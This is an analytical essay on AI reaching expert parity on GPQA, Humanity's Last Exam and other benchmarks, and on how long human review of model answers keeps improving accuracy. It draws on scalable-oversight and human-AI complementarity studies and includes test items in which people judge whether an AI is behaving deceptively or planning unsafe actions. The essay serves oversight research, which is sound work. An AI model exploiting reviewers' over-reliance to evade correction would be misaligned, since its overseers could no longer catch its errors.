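Rein, Hou and colleagues released GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") in November 2023. Its 448 four-option questions cover biology, physics and chemistry. A specialist wrote each question, and a second specialist in the same field answered it and commented. The writer could then revise the question before a third specialist tried it. Skilled people from other fields also tried the questions with unrestricted web access. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), these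 non-experts spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question and scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The specialists chose the question writer's answer on 65% of all the questions collected, which is the figure people quote as expert accuracy. The other 35% includes both specialists' mistakes and faults in the questions. GPQA reports that in about a quarter of these disagreements, the specialists described their own mistakes in their comments. Counting those questions as sound leaves about 26% in doubt and 74% apparently sound.

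The 74% figure is an estimate of the share of questions that have an objective answer, though people sometimes quote it as a corrected score for the experts. The experts' accuracy on sound questions would be 65% if none of the doubtful questions were faulty and 88% (65 of every 74) if all of them were.

Most published model scores come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Its creators kept a question if most non-experts got it wrong and either both specialists got it right or one did and the other made a clear mistake. The World Economic Forum concedes that its comparison of experts with models is imperfect. One problem is that the experts' 65% score covers all the questions collected, while the models' scores cover only Diamond. Scoring the specialists on Diamond alone would also be unfair, because the creators used the specialists' answers to select its questions.

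### The parity date and the missing review

OpenAI recruited new experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions, and *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 was the first model to beat them. The experts scored just under 70%, while o1 scored 78% overall and 93% on physics, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. AI therefore reached parity with experts on these questions in about September 2024.

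The specialists' own mistakes were probably the main cause of the original disagreements. If faulty questions had caused most of the disagreements, experts should have done far better on Diamond, which leaves out most of the doubtful questions, but the new experts did only about five points better.

The table lists the best-known scores since then. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 come from OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), those for GPT-4o and Gemini from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, and the latest from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Small gaps between rows mean little because testers' methods differ. Vals AI, for example, gave o1 only 73%.

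| Date | Model | Score | Most that a review could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | 61 points |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 50% | 50 points |
| September 2024 | o1 | 78% | 22 points |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 92% | 8 points |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% | 4.5 points |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 3.7 points |

The last column is the model's error rate, which is the most any reviewer could add to its accuracy. If experts who score 70% erred independently of the model, the opportunity was about 15% of questions at the parity date and is now about 2.6%. An expert who caught half of GPT-6 Astra's errors would have to change fewer than 2% of its right answers to wrong ones to improve its accuracy. Working alone, the same expert would get about 30% of the questions wrong.

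Measuring the gain from review would be cheap. GPQA paid experts nearly $100 an hour, and checking a question took roughly 15 minutes. At those rates, having two experts each review one model's answers to all 198 questions would cost about $10,000. GPT-6 Astra makes too few mistakes for a useful estimate of the share reviewers catch, but reviews of answers from GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5.2 would show how quickly the gain shrank.

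### The last seven errors

GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, so it misses about seven Diamond questions, though those may not all be mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical method for finding questions on which models tend to disagree with the answer key. The method flagged six of 165 Diamond questions. At that rate, it would flag about seven of all 198.

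The flagged questions may not be the ones GPT-6 Astra misses, and different models can make the same mistake. The study treated GPQA's key as correct. But one flagged question asks which problems are the "most common" sources of difficult-to-spot errors in genomics. The key lists two, the models' leading alternative adds a third, and a specialist could reasonably defend either answer.

Models can also be marked correct on faulty questions. One GPQA physics question concerns Kraus operators, which describe how a process such as noise changes a quantum state. The question misuses the term and contains a wrong coefficient, but a physicist could still find the intended option by checking which choices met some basic conditions. Near the top of the scale, a model may therefore score higher by getting better at guessing what question writers meant.

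By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) was calling GPQA "clearly saturated". Vals AI has stopped running GPQA on new models. The top ten models on Vals AI's final list are within 2.3 points of each other, a difference of fewer than five questions.

### Humanity's Last Exam and its wrong answers

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), in January 2025. Models were already scoring above 90% on popular tests, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* article on the exam. HLE has 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Nobody is an expert in all of them, so the exam has no obvious expert-alone accuracy for setting a parity date.

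The benchmark's organisers favoured questions that leading models failed, which also favours questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong reference answers, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. Removing every question where the models' answers match the reference leaves 190 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones. The faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%.

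Audits have found similar error rates. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 HLE physics questions, 16 of which had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to a question on metal fatigue depends on the maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer is based on ten million, but one million is equally standard.

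Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole exam, confirming 668 questions as they stood, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only an answer's explanation, which doesn't affect scores. The table gives results on the text-only questions. Its last two columns include only those where the team changed the question or the answer.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Revised only, original | Revised only, corrected |
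|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

For most of the models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the revised questions, which implies the team changed the question or answer for roughly a quarter of the items in the text-only exam. A model that knew every right answer might have scored as little as 74% on the original. The errors also affected the ranking, since GPT-5.2 was third of these four models on the revised questions before correction and first afterwards.

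One of the corrected questions concerns speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model should accept the draft if the two models are identical. The answer in the key was less than 100% of the time, because of tiny numerical differences between computer operations. In theory the answer is exactly 100%, so a model that answered correctly based on the algorithm was marked wrong.

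The corrected scores may be a little too high. Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, used answers from frontier models to help find suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but an unsure expert might have sided with the models.

Some of the 689 uncertain questions fell outside the team's expertise, while on others the experts disagreed or lacked an authoritative source. Reviewers who can't tell whether a reference answer is right, even with a worked solution beside it, are unlikely to correct a model's answer reliably. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

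### Viruses, brains and laboratory work

Some tests come closer to what scientists do. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, asks about practical laboratory problems, often with an image to interpret. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them.

The parity date had therefore passed by April 2025, but a review could still have helped. Because o3 was wrong more often than right, the catch rate needed to be only about 0.8 times the false-override rate. For GPT-6 Astra on GPQA, it would need to be 26 times the false-override rate. It is unclear whether virologists could have achieved even the lower ratio. Other virologists wrote the answer key, so the experts' score of 22.1% also means that they seldom agreed with their colleagues' answers.

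Neuroscience has a test whose answer key depends less on expert opinion. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo and colleagues showed experts and models two versions of a study's abstract, one with the real findings and one with altered findings. Models picked the real version 81.4% of the time on average, and experts 63.4%. Yáñez and colleagues combined experts' judgements with models' on the same task, so their result is the best evidence in science that people can remain useful after models match them, though the models they tested are now old.

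The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, keeps its own expert baselines. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models first matched PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and exceeded them by up to 60% by late 2025. o1 also overtook experts on GPQA in 2024, so GPQA's multiple-choice format probably doesn't explain that result.

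### Judging a literature review

Models have done less well when a task has no short answer. OpenAI's FrontierScience test, from December 2025, includes 100 olympiad-style questions and 60 research tasks whose answers a model grades against a ten-point rubric. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad-style questions and 25% on the research tasks, where an answer needed at least seven points to count as correct. OpenAI threw out some tasks that its own models had solved, which lowers those models' scores. There is no score for scientists on the same tasks, so the 25% doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 does better or worse than they would.

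Epoch AI suggests evaluating AI systems on open-ended work the way people already judge each other, such as by whether a system can win a best-paper award. This makes expert opinion the standard for judging answers again. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied something like peer review to literature reviews. They recruited 105 people with experience writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. Each expert compared two anonymous drafts on four specific criteria and on overall usefulness.

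Experts preferred human drafts to AI drafts. Of the 904 matches between the two that had a winner, AI drafts won 208, or 23%. Based on the experts' choices, human drafts had a rating of 1,669 and the best AI system, GPT-5.2, had 1,449. When a Qwen model judged a sample of the same matches, it gave GPT-5.2 a rating of 2,490 and the human drafts 310.

The model judge could still tell good AI drafts from bad ones. With the human drafts left out, it ranked the nine AI systems almost the same way the experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The two rankings differ mainly in the position of human writing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge wrongly scored model-like fluency as quality.

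| Criterion | Human lead over GPT-5.2, in rating points | Agreement between experts | Agreement between two model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 155 | 83% | 78% |
| Support for claims | 29 | 56% | 75% |
| Structure | 180 | 64% | 75% |
| Research suggestions | 249 | 56% | 74% |
| Overall usefulness | 220 | 86% | 75% |

Humans seem to lead partly because they are more accurate. Whether a review omits an important paper is nearly a factual question, and experts agreed on coverage 83% of the time. A specialist who read GPT-5.2's draft could probably add missing papers without making the rest much worse, just as a physician can add a missing dose.

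The lead on research suggestions is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues write that experts agreed more than the model judges did on structure and suggestions, but their figures show the opposite. Even if one draft in each pair really had better suggestions, the square-root limit proved by Xu and colleagues implies that experts who agree 56% of the time could pick it at most about 75% of the time on average. Individual taste may explain much of the disagreement, but the experts may also have found good suggestions hard to recognise.

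Zhao and colleagues then showed the judge examples of experts' choices, which raised its correlation with the experts' overall ranking from 0.47 to 0.79. This suggests a model can learn much of what experts prefer. The largest improvement was on research suggestions, from 0.43 to 0.84. For that criterion, however, they also showed the judge suggestions taken only from human drafts, so it may have learned to recognise human writing rather than good ideas.

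Later results could help separate accuracy from taste. Researchers could save the suggestions from human and AI drafts, hide their origin, and check a few years later which ones led to successful experiments. They would need to fund work on a random selection from both sources, because otherwise scientists would mostly pursue the ideas that already appealed to them.

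## Whether AI assistance keeps reviewers useful for longer

A reviewer who can no longer improve a model's answers unaided might still do so with help from AI. An assistant could, for example, find the relevant page of a court file or list the arguments against an answer. Such help usually makes people more accurate. But it postpones the zero-gain date only if people with help are more accurate than the model alone, and experiments have shown this far less often.

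### Gains over people and losses against AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to expert review. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

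The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One of the studies shows both patterns with the same experimental design, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
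|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The break-even formula implies that people corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes about birds, and that they replaced at least 5% of its right answers about the hotel reviews with wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves, but did not test this.

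Taken literally, these results imply that expert review stops improving on AI answers at about the time AI reaches parity with experts. That is probably too early. The average loss combines experiments where the AI was slightly ahead with others where it was far ahead, so people may still help for a while after parity. Most of the experiments also used older, non-generative AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. They included 420 papers, nearly all of them new. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone, a larger loss than in 2024. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong.

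The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. This is only an association, and the 2024 analysis included just three experiments that divided the work in advance, which showed no significant gain. Still, the association is a reason to doubt that reviewing finished answers is the best use of an expert.

### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

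The 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues produced the main encouraging result for oversight. It tested participants on four-option exam questions and on stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question.

| Questions | People alone | Model alone, best method | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Stories | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

Participants appeared to question the model skillfully. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic, asked about each option separately, and restarted the conversation to see whether its answer would change.

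Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation for the exam results, which is that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Participants did best when they asked the model nothing. When they did consult it, they took an average of 4.5 turns in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. The transcripts don't establish whether this explanation is right, since people may have talked for longer about harder questions.

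Participants could have reached their assisted score by taking the model's answer whenever they didn't know the answer themselves, without catching any of its mistakes by questioning it. Suppose they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest, which would give them an unaided score of about 57%. If they instead took the model's answer on every question they didn't know, and it was right on 57% of those, their score would rise to about 75%, which matches the actual result.

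This strategy helps only on questions that people know and the model gets wrong. The gain is about 15 points if the model is right on 66% of the questions people know, and two points if it is right on 95%. But people are sometimes wrong when they think they know the answer. If one in 20 of their confident answers is wrong, the strategy stops helping once the model reaches 95% on those questions.

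The explanation doesn't work for the stories, because nobody knew the plots in advance, and conversation length was unrelated to accuracy there. Participants used the model to search the text instead. One asked it for a quotation containing the answer, then checked the quotation against the story.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiments with two-choice questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people could chat with a model before answering. The model alone scored 75% and the people who used it scored 69%. A group that first read arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model. According to an extended version of the paper (2025), those arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

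In the main experiment, which allowed more time, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look into. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants with the suggestions scored 73% and those without scored 74%, so after roughly 16 hours of research each, they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer.

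Their research also made the non-experts more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong. Some said they had concluded that the AI was right because they found nothing to contradict it. This is a poor inference, because a non-expert reading a surgery textbook might not recognise a contradiction. GPT-4's suggestions were not much help either. For the questions it had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

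### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% by giving human raters only the 280 sentences their AI fact-checker was least sure about. They ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs agreed. When confidence was 62% or lower, the raters decided.

The raters led the AI by 10.8 points on those sentences, which made up 14.6% of the total, so the overall gain was 1.6 points, or about 30 sentences.

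The team then tested nine kinds of help on the low-confidence sentences, with a separate group of raters for each and a tenth group working unaided. Some raters saw only web search results and quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Others also saw its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence.

Only the search results with quotations raised overall accuracy significantly, from 67.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. These raters did not see the AI's verdict. When it was right, the search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, a difference that could be chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at about 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, which researchers call *over-reliance*. Offering to double people's hourly pay for accurate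 work did not eliminate it.

With evidence and a majority vote, raters scored 84.5% on the 280 sentences, and routing those sentences to them raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Much of that second improvement may not have come from the evidence. Jain and colleagues let people who had taken part before join the experiment, and acknowledge that practice may explain some of the result.

In a later wave, the practised raters did no better with the evidence than without it, because they no longer needed the help. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them significantly less accurate. Routing still reached 90.3%, so practice could account for about half of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. The comparison is rough because that wave collected fewer ratings per sentence.

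The team also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which it reported the gain, which inflates the result. The checker was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and checkers built on newer models may leave fewer sentences on which people do better.

### More varied tasks and newer models

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) applied similar methods to 1,886 questions from nine tests, including GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and three tests of spotting deception. More than 420 people answered online. The final comparison used held-back questions and left out one test that GPT-5-mini had nearly mastered. On these questions, the model scored 68.9% and the people's majority vote scored 49.9%.

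Routing could have raised accuracy by up to 8.9 points, but it raised it by only 0.4, to 69.3%. On 952 questions, that is about four more right answers out of a possible 85 or so. The study was far too small to detect an effect of that size, so the gain could be luck.

The main obstacle was identifying the questions on which to trust people. GPT-5-mini's confidence only weakly predicted its mistakes, and on the deception tests it predicted them no better than chance. People and the model made especially different mistakes on two of those tests, so knowing when to trust people could have helped there. On one of the two, people tended to recognise manipulation, while GPT-5-mini tended to recognise technical threats.

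Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on 122 of the questions where it was least confident. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right. On questions the model had got wrong, the increase was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. About two-thirds of the overall improvement therefore came on questions where the model needed no correction.

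Splitting each question into smaller parts avoided that problem but created another. In the deception tests, people had to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini wrote smaller questions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about the AI's behaviour.

Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement, but their routing gained nothing on average. They also tried to prevent over-reliance by listing Sonnet's top three answers in random order, without showing which one it ranked first.

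Raters still tended to choose Sonnet's top answer even when its verdict was hidden. On a test about detecting lies, when that answer was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, far less often than chance. Perhaps Sonnet wrote more persuasive explanations for its top answer, or perhaps the wrong answers that seemed plausible to people were also the ones Sonnet tended to choose.

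In Shi and colleagues' other method, people helped Gemini with parts of a question. On a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work. People's accuracy on the questions Gemini had got wrong fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with it, a similar drop to that among people who used Sonnet's list. Both kinds of help also made people worse at recognising unsafe plans by AI agents. They identified 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans unaided, 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the divided questions.

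### How help can raise accuracy and still reduce corrections

Suppose help leads a person to adopt the model's answer on a share *d* of questions, regardless of whether it is right, and to give their own answer on the others. If *a* and *h* are the accuracies of the model and the unaided person,

accuracy with help = *h* + *d*(*a* − *h*).

If the model is more accurate than the person, every increase in *d* makes the person more accurate. But even at *d* = 1, when they copy everything, they only match the model. This would produce the pattern in both meta-analyses, where people with AI beat people alone but not the AI. For people to beat a more accurate model, the assistance must lead them to defer mainly when the model is right.

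Copying is often sensible. Someone who can't tell which of GPT-4's answers are wrong, and who would otherwise guess between two options, does best by accepting them all. Their score is then 75%, the same as GPT-4's.

We can use Shi and colleagues' results to check how selectively people deferred to the model. The table's figures for people with help follow from the reported accuracies. *Risk* is again the share of questions that only the model gets right.

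| Condition | Opportunity | Risk | People's lead over the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 12.7% | 15.5% | −2.8 points |
| With Sonnet's list | 7.1% | 10.7% | −3.6 points |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 13.2% | 14.2% | −0.9 points |
| With Gemini's divided questions | 8.0% | 6.9% | +1.1 points |

Sonnet's list removed 44% of the opportunity but only 31% of the risk, so it was worse than indiscriminate copying. The divided questions removed more risk than opportunity, and people finished about a point ahead of Gemini. That is the right kind of change, but too small to rely on. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the help, partly because on two of the eight tests Gemini could search the web when it answered alone but not when it assisted people.

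Both kinds of help also reduced how much a router could gain from people's answers. A perfect router could have gained 12.7 points over Sonnet by using people's unaided answers, compared with 7.1 points by using the answers they gave after seeing the list. This is another reason to collect people's unaided answers first.

AI assistance can also make people's confidence less informative. In Bowman and colleagues' trial, average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80% when people could use the model. On 84 questions, the group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. A router that relied on such confidence would choose the person too often.

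### What carries over to specialists

The participants in these oversight trials were crowd workers, freelancers and other hired raters, most of whom knew little about the subjects. A surgeon checking an answer about surgery already knows more of the answers and is more likely to notice a contradiction. Recchia and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both warn that experts might produce different results. *AutoAnalysis* found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did, although this gain was relative to people working alone, not to the AI alone.

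The effect sizes therefore shouldn't be applied to specialists, but the mechanism probably should, because it requires only that the reviewer is less accurate than the model and can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Scientists are now in that position on GPQA, and generalist physicians are on many written cases. There is also direct evidence of over-reliance among professionals. Physicians in the rheumatology trial relied on their AI tool too much, and programmers who edited CriticGPT's critiques removed false alarms but seldom added bugs it had missed.

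The law students who reviewed debt cases in Los Angeles did better. Worledge and colleagues' assistant highlighted the passages in the original court documents behind each recommendation. The students caught most of its mistakes and worked about 26% faster than students without it. They could often check a recommendation by looking at a date or an address, which is much easier than deciding whether a medical argument is sound. Specialists may therefore keep improving on AI answers for longer when an assistant can point to something they can check. The students also saw the assistant's verdicts, so we can't tell from this trial whether the highlighted passages alone would have worked better.

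Jain and colleagues' practised raters may be the best guide to how specialists would respond to AI assistance. As the raters became more skilled, seeing evidence stopped helping them and seeing the model's verdicts became harmful. Specialists may already be at that stage when they start reviewing. If so, showing them the model's conclusion first, as most products do, could bring forward the date when their review stops improving the model's answers.

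Nobody has repeated the same kind of help with specialists over several generations of models, so the number of extra months it might keep them useful is unknown. The published scores also don't show whether the assistant helped or hindered the two participants whom Bowman and colleagues excluded for being too good, which might have offered a clue.

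## Projecting the date in each domain

The break-even formula gives the gain from review for one model on one day. A forecast also requires the formula's three inputs for future models: model-alone accuracy (*a*), the catch rate (*c*) and the false-override rate (*f*). No domain has a record of all three over several years, so the method is easiest to follow with invented numbers.

### From dated scores to a zero-gain date

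A straight line through a model's accuracy scores soon passes 100%. Forecasters avoid this by fitting the *log-odds* of accuracy, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which have no upper limit. If a model improves from 80% to 90% and then to 95%, its odds of being right are 4 to 1, then 9 to 1, then 19 to 1. Each step slightly more than doubles the odds, so the log-odds rise by similar amounts.

The procedure has five steps:

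1. Choose one fixed set of questions and collect the score of the best model available at each of several dates, using the same settings and scoring.
2. Fit a straight line to the log-odds of those scores, then convert the projected log-odds back into an error rate, 1 − *a*.
3. Have experts review answers from at least two generations of models, and project *c* and *f* separately.
4. Find the date when (1 − *a*)*c* = *af*. The model's error rate on that date is *f*/(*c* + *f*).
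5. Repeat the calculation thousands of times on random resamples of the questions, reviewers and models. The middle 95% of the resulting dates is the interval.

Suppose a model gets 20% of answers wrong today and its error rate halves every year. Reviewers correct 40% of the errors but make 2% of the right answers wrong. Review stops helping when the model's error rate falls to 0.02/0.42, or 4.8%. That is a 4.2-fold reduction, which takes 2.07 halvings, or about 25 months. If the experts score 85% unaided, the model reaches parity with them after about five months, so review keeps improving accuracy for another 20 months.

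If the catch rate also halves every year because the easiest errors disappear first, review stops helping after about 13 months.

| Months from now | Model's error rate | Gain if *c* stays at 40% | Gain if *c* halves yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | +6.4 points | +6.4 points |
| 12 | 10% | +2.2 points | +0.2 points |
| 24 | 5% | +0.1 points | −1.4 points |
| 36 | 2.5% | −1.0 points | −1.8 points |

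Even if reviewers keep catching the same share of errors, two-thirds of the benefit of review disappears in the first year. An organisation that pays for review may want to stop well before the date when it no longer improves the answers.

In a trial of 1,000 questions, the catch rate and false-override rate would be estimated from 80 catches among 200 errors and 16 false overrides among 800 right answers. Sampling error in those counts alone gives a 95% interval of about 16 to 33 months for the zero-gain date, and most of that width comes from the false overrides. If the halving time is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 9 to 16 months, the interval for the date widens to roughly 15 to 38 months. That still excludes the 13-month answer, so a forecaster who measures the catch rate only once could report a wide interval and still miss the date.

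### Key errors and second reviewers

Random errors in the answer key make a model seem to improve more slowly. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong, and neither the model nor the experts share the mistakes. If the model's true error rate falls from 20% to 10% in the first year, its measured error rate falls from 24% to 14.5%. A forecaster using the measured rates would infer a halving time of 16.5 months and put the zero-gain date at 33 months, eight months too late. If reviewers share the key's mistakes, the projected date could be later still, or the projection might never reach zero gain.

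A second reviewer can postpone the real date. Suppose a second expert must confirm each change the first expert makes, and confirms half of the good changes and a quarter of the bad ones. Then *c* is 20% and *f* is 0.5%, and review helps for 36 months instead of 25. But the initial gain is only 3.6 points, compared with 6.4 for one reviewer, because half of the good changes are lost. Two reviewers do better than one only after the first 18 months.

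The zero-gain date would be more than six years away if the two experts made their catches and mistakes independently, which is unlikely.

### How much of the AI's information the expert already has

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a theory of how a person's contribution changes as AI improves. They treat the evidence on a question as a large pool of cues, such as test results, patterns in old records and how tired a patient looks. The person and the AI each have some of these cues and make an estimate from them. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has.

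When overlap is low, two weak opinions can together provide strong evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one flags a patient and the other hasn't been consulted, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

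But people often combine opinions badly. Amin and colleagues assume *correlation neglect*, where a person treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence even when it rests partly on the same cues as their own. A physician who has studied an X-ray and then sees an AI's reading of the same X-ray would count that evidence twice. The harm depends on how much the cues overlap, which leads to three paths from human-only to AI-only decisions.

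The table shows these paths when the person's cues are as informative as the background knowledge everyone starts with. Precision is the inverse of the variance of an estimate's errors.

| Overlap | Best decision-maker as the AI improves | AI alone becomes best when its precision exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Person with AI, then AI alone | 2.6 times the person's |
| 45% | Person with AI, then AI alone | 1.5 times the person's |
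| 67% | Person alone, then person with AI, then AI alone | 1.1 times the person's |
| 85% | Person alone, then AI alone | the person's |

If the AI's precision doubled every year, a person with 25% overlap would keep adding accuracy for about 16 months after parity. A person with 67% overlap would do so for less than two months, and one with 85% overlap would stop adding accuracy at parity. At 67% overlap, the AI also makes the person's decisions worse until it is about 68% as precise as the person.

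Amin and colleagues argue that overlap should stay roughly constant within a domain as AI improves. Suppose an AI can access 80 cues, of which an expert knows 30. If an early model picks up 16 of the 80 at random, the expert will know about six of them. A later model that picks up 64 will share about 24 with the expert. The overlap is about 37.5% of the model's cues both times.

This is less reassuring for the expert than it seems, because the expert has less and less to add even though the overlap is constant. Suppose the expert also knows ten cues that no AI can access, for a total of 40. The early model lacks 34 of the expert's cues, and the later one lacks only 16. A model that used everything it could access would lack only those ten, such as what a physician feels when pressing on an abdomen.

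The assumption of a random draw is also doubtful. Language models probably learn widely published facts first, and experts know many of those too, so the overlap might start high and fall as models learn more obscure material. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that new sensors or changes in how people work could also alter the overlap.

They also assume that people never learn to use the AI better. In their model, someone who correctly allowed for shared evidence would never do worse than the AI alone, so the eventual switch to AI-only decisions comes entirely from correlation neglect. Real reviewers make other mistakes. For example, physicians in the rheumatology trial relied too much on their tool, which is different from counting evidence twice. Better training or a better interface might postpone the zero-gain date by an unknown amount.

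Nobody has measured the overlap. Error correlation is the closest available substitute, and Shi and colleagues found it was lower between people and models (0.41) than between the Sonnet and Gemini models (0.60). They also found that questions only people got right were relatively more common in tests of deception than in tests of bias, which fits the idea that overlap depends on the domain. But the models were all from the same period, so testing whether overlap stays stable would require comparing the same people with several generations of models.

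### When people stopped helping chess engines

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that could beat them. Between 2005 and 2008, players in eight *freestyle* tournaments could use any computer help they liked. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* reports that in one of them, three grandmasters with computers and human helpers eliminated all but one of the opponents that relied mainly on a computer.

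*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* reports a larger comparison of 850 freestyle performances with a similar number by engines playing alone in the same years. It scored the moves using Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013. Freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 best scores for choosing the same moves as Stockfish, but slightly fewer than half of the best scores for keeping errors small. Matching an engine's moves is a questionable measure of what people add, since a team could do it by picking well among several engines' suggestions. The combined evidence suggests that people were still contributing a little about ten years after Deep Blue's victory.

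Their contribution also depended on time. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* reports that many players wanted longer games, mainly because these might give the human a better chance to take part.

We can't use chess to test the break-even formula because nobody recorded how often people overruled their engines or how often they were right to. Even the zero-gain date is uncertain. *AI in Chess* (2026), an informal summary that deserves little weight, puts it at about 2014, while Emanuel and colleagues put it at 2017. Either way, people kept helping for far longer after parity than they seem to have on HealthBench, so forecasters can't apply one standard delay to every domain.

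### ForecastBench's projection and the result

On ForecastBench, the set of questions about future events, the experts are *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

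*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, autumn 2025) reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. The leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The researchers extended that trend in a straight line to estimate when models would match superforecasters, both overall and on each of two types of question. *Dataset questions* are generated from sources such as economic statistics, while *market questions* come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast events.

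| Questions | Projected parity date (95% interval) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 (November 2025 to April 2027) | AI matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
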